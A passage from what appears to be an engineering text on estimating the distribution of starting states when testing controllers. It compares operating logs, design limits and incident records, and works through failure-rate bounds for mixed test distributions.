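Every sampling limit in this section refers to a deployment distribution that engineers can only estimate. Three kinds of records help them estimate it, but each is incomplete.

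Operating logs show which starts occur and how often, but they can miss rare ones. A log of 300 independent starts has a 74% chance of containing no example of a start that occurs once in 1,000 times. The logged starts also depend on who or what was in control. In Wu and colleagues' back-to-back tasks, for example, a different controller would have left the objects in different places for the next task. If operators always shut a reactor down before it overheats, its log contains no hot restarts, although a new controller may have to handle one.

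Design limits, such as the highest permitted temperature or speed, cover starts that nobody has recorded. They don't indicate how likely those starts are, and they usually treat each variable separately. A reactor's temperature and initiator can each be within their limits while the combination is dangerous. A fault can also push a machine beyond its limits before the controller takes over.

Incident records describe the rare starts that logs miss. But they seldom show how often the same start ended safely, so an engineer can't calculate a failure rate from them. Near misses often go unreported, and a report may describe the crash in detail without recording the state a few seconds earlier, when a controller could still have prevented it.

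An engineer can combine these records in one test, for example by drawing 95% of the starts at random from the logs and 5% from a broad distribution over the design limits, with impossible combinations removed. Starts reconstructed from incidents serve as separate tests because someone picked them deliberately.

If 300 such random starts produce no failure, the limit on the failure rate is about 1.05% as long as deployment follows the logs. If every deployment start came from the broad distribution, some starts could be 20 times likelier than in the test, and the limit would be 20%. If only a tenth of deployment starts came from it, no start would be more than twice as likely as in the test, and the limit would be 2%. The engineer can check which case is closest by recording the state at each takeover after the controller enters service.
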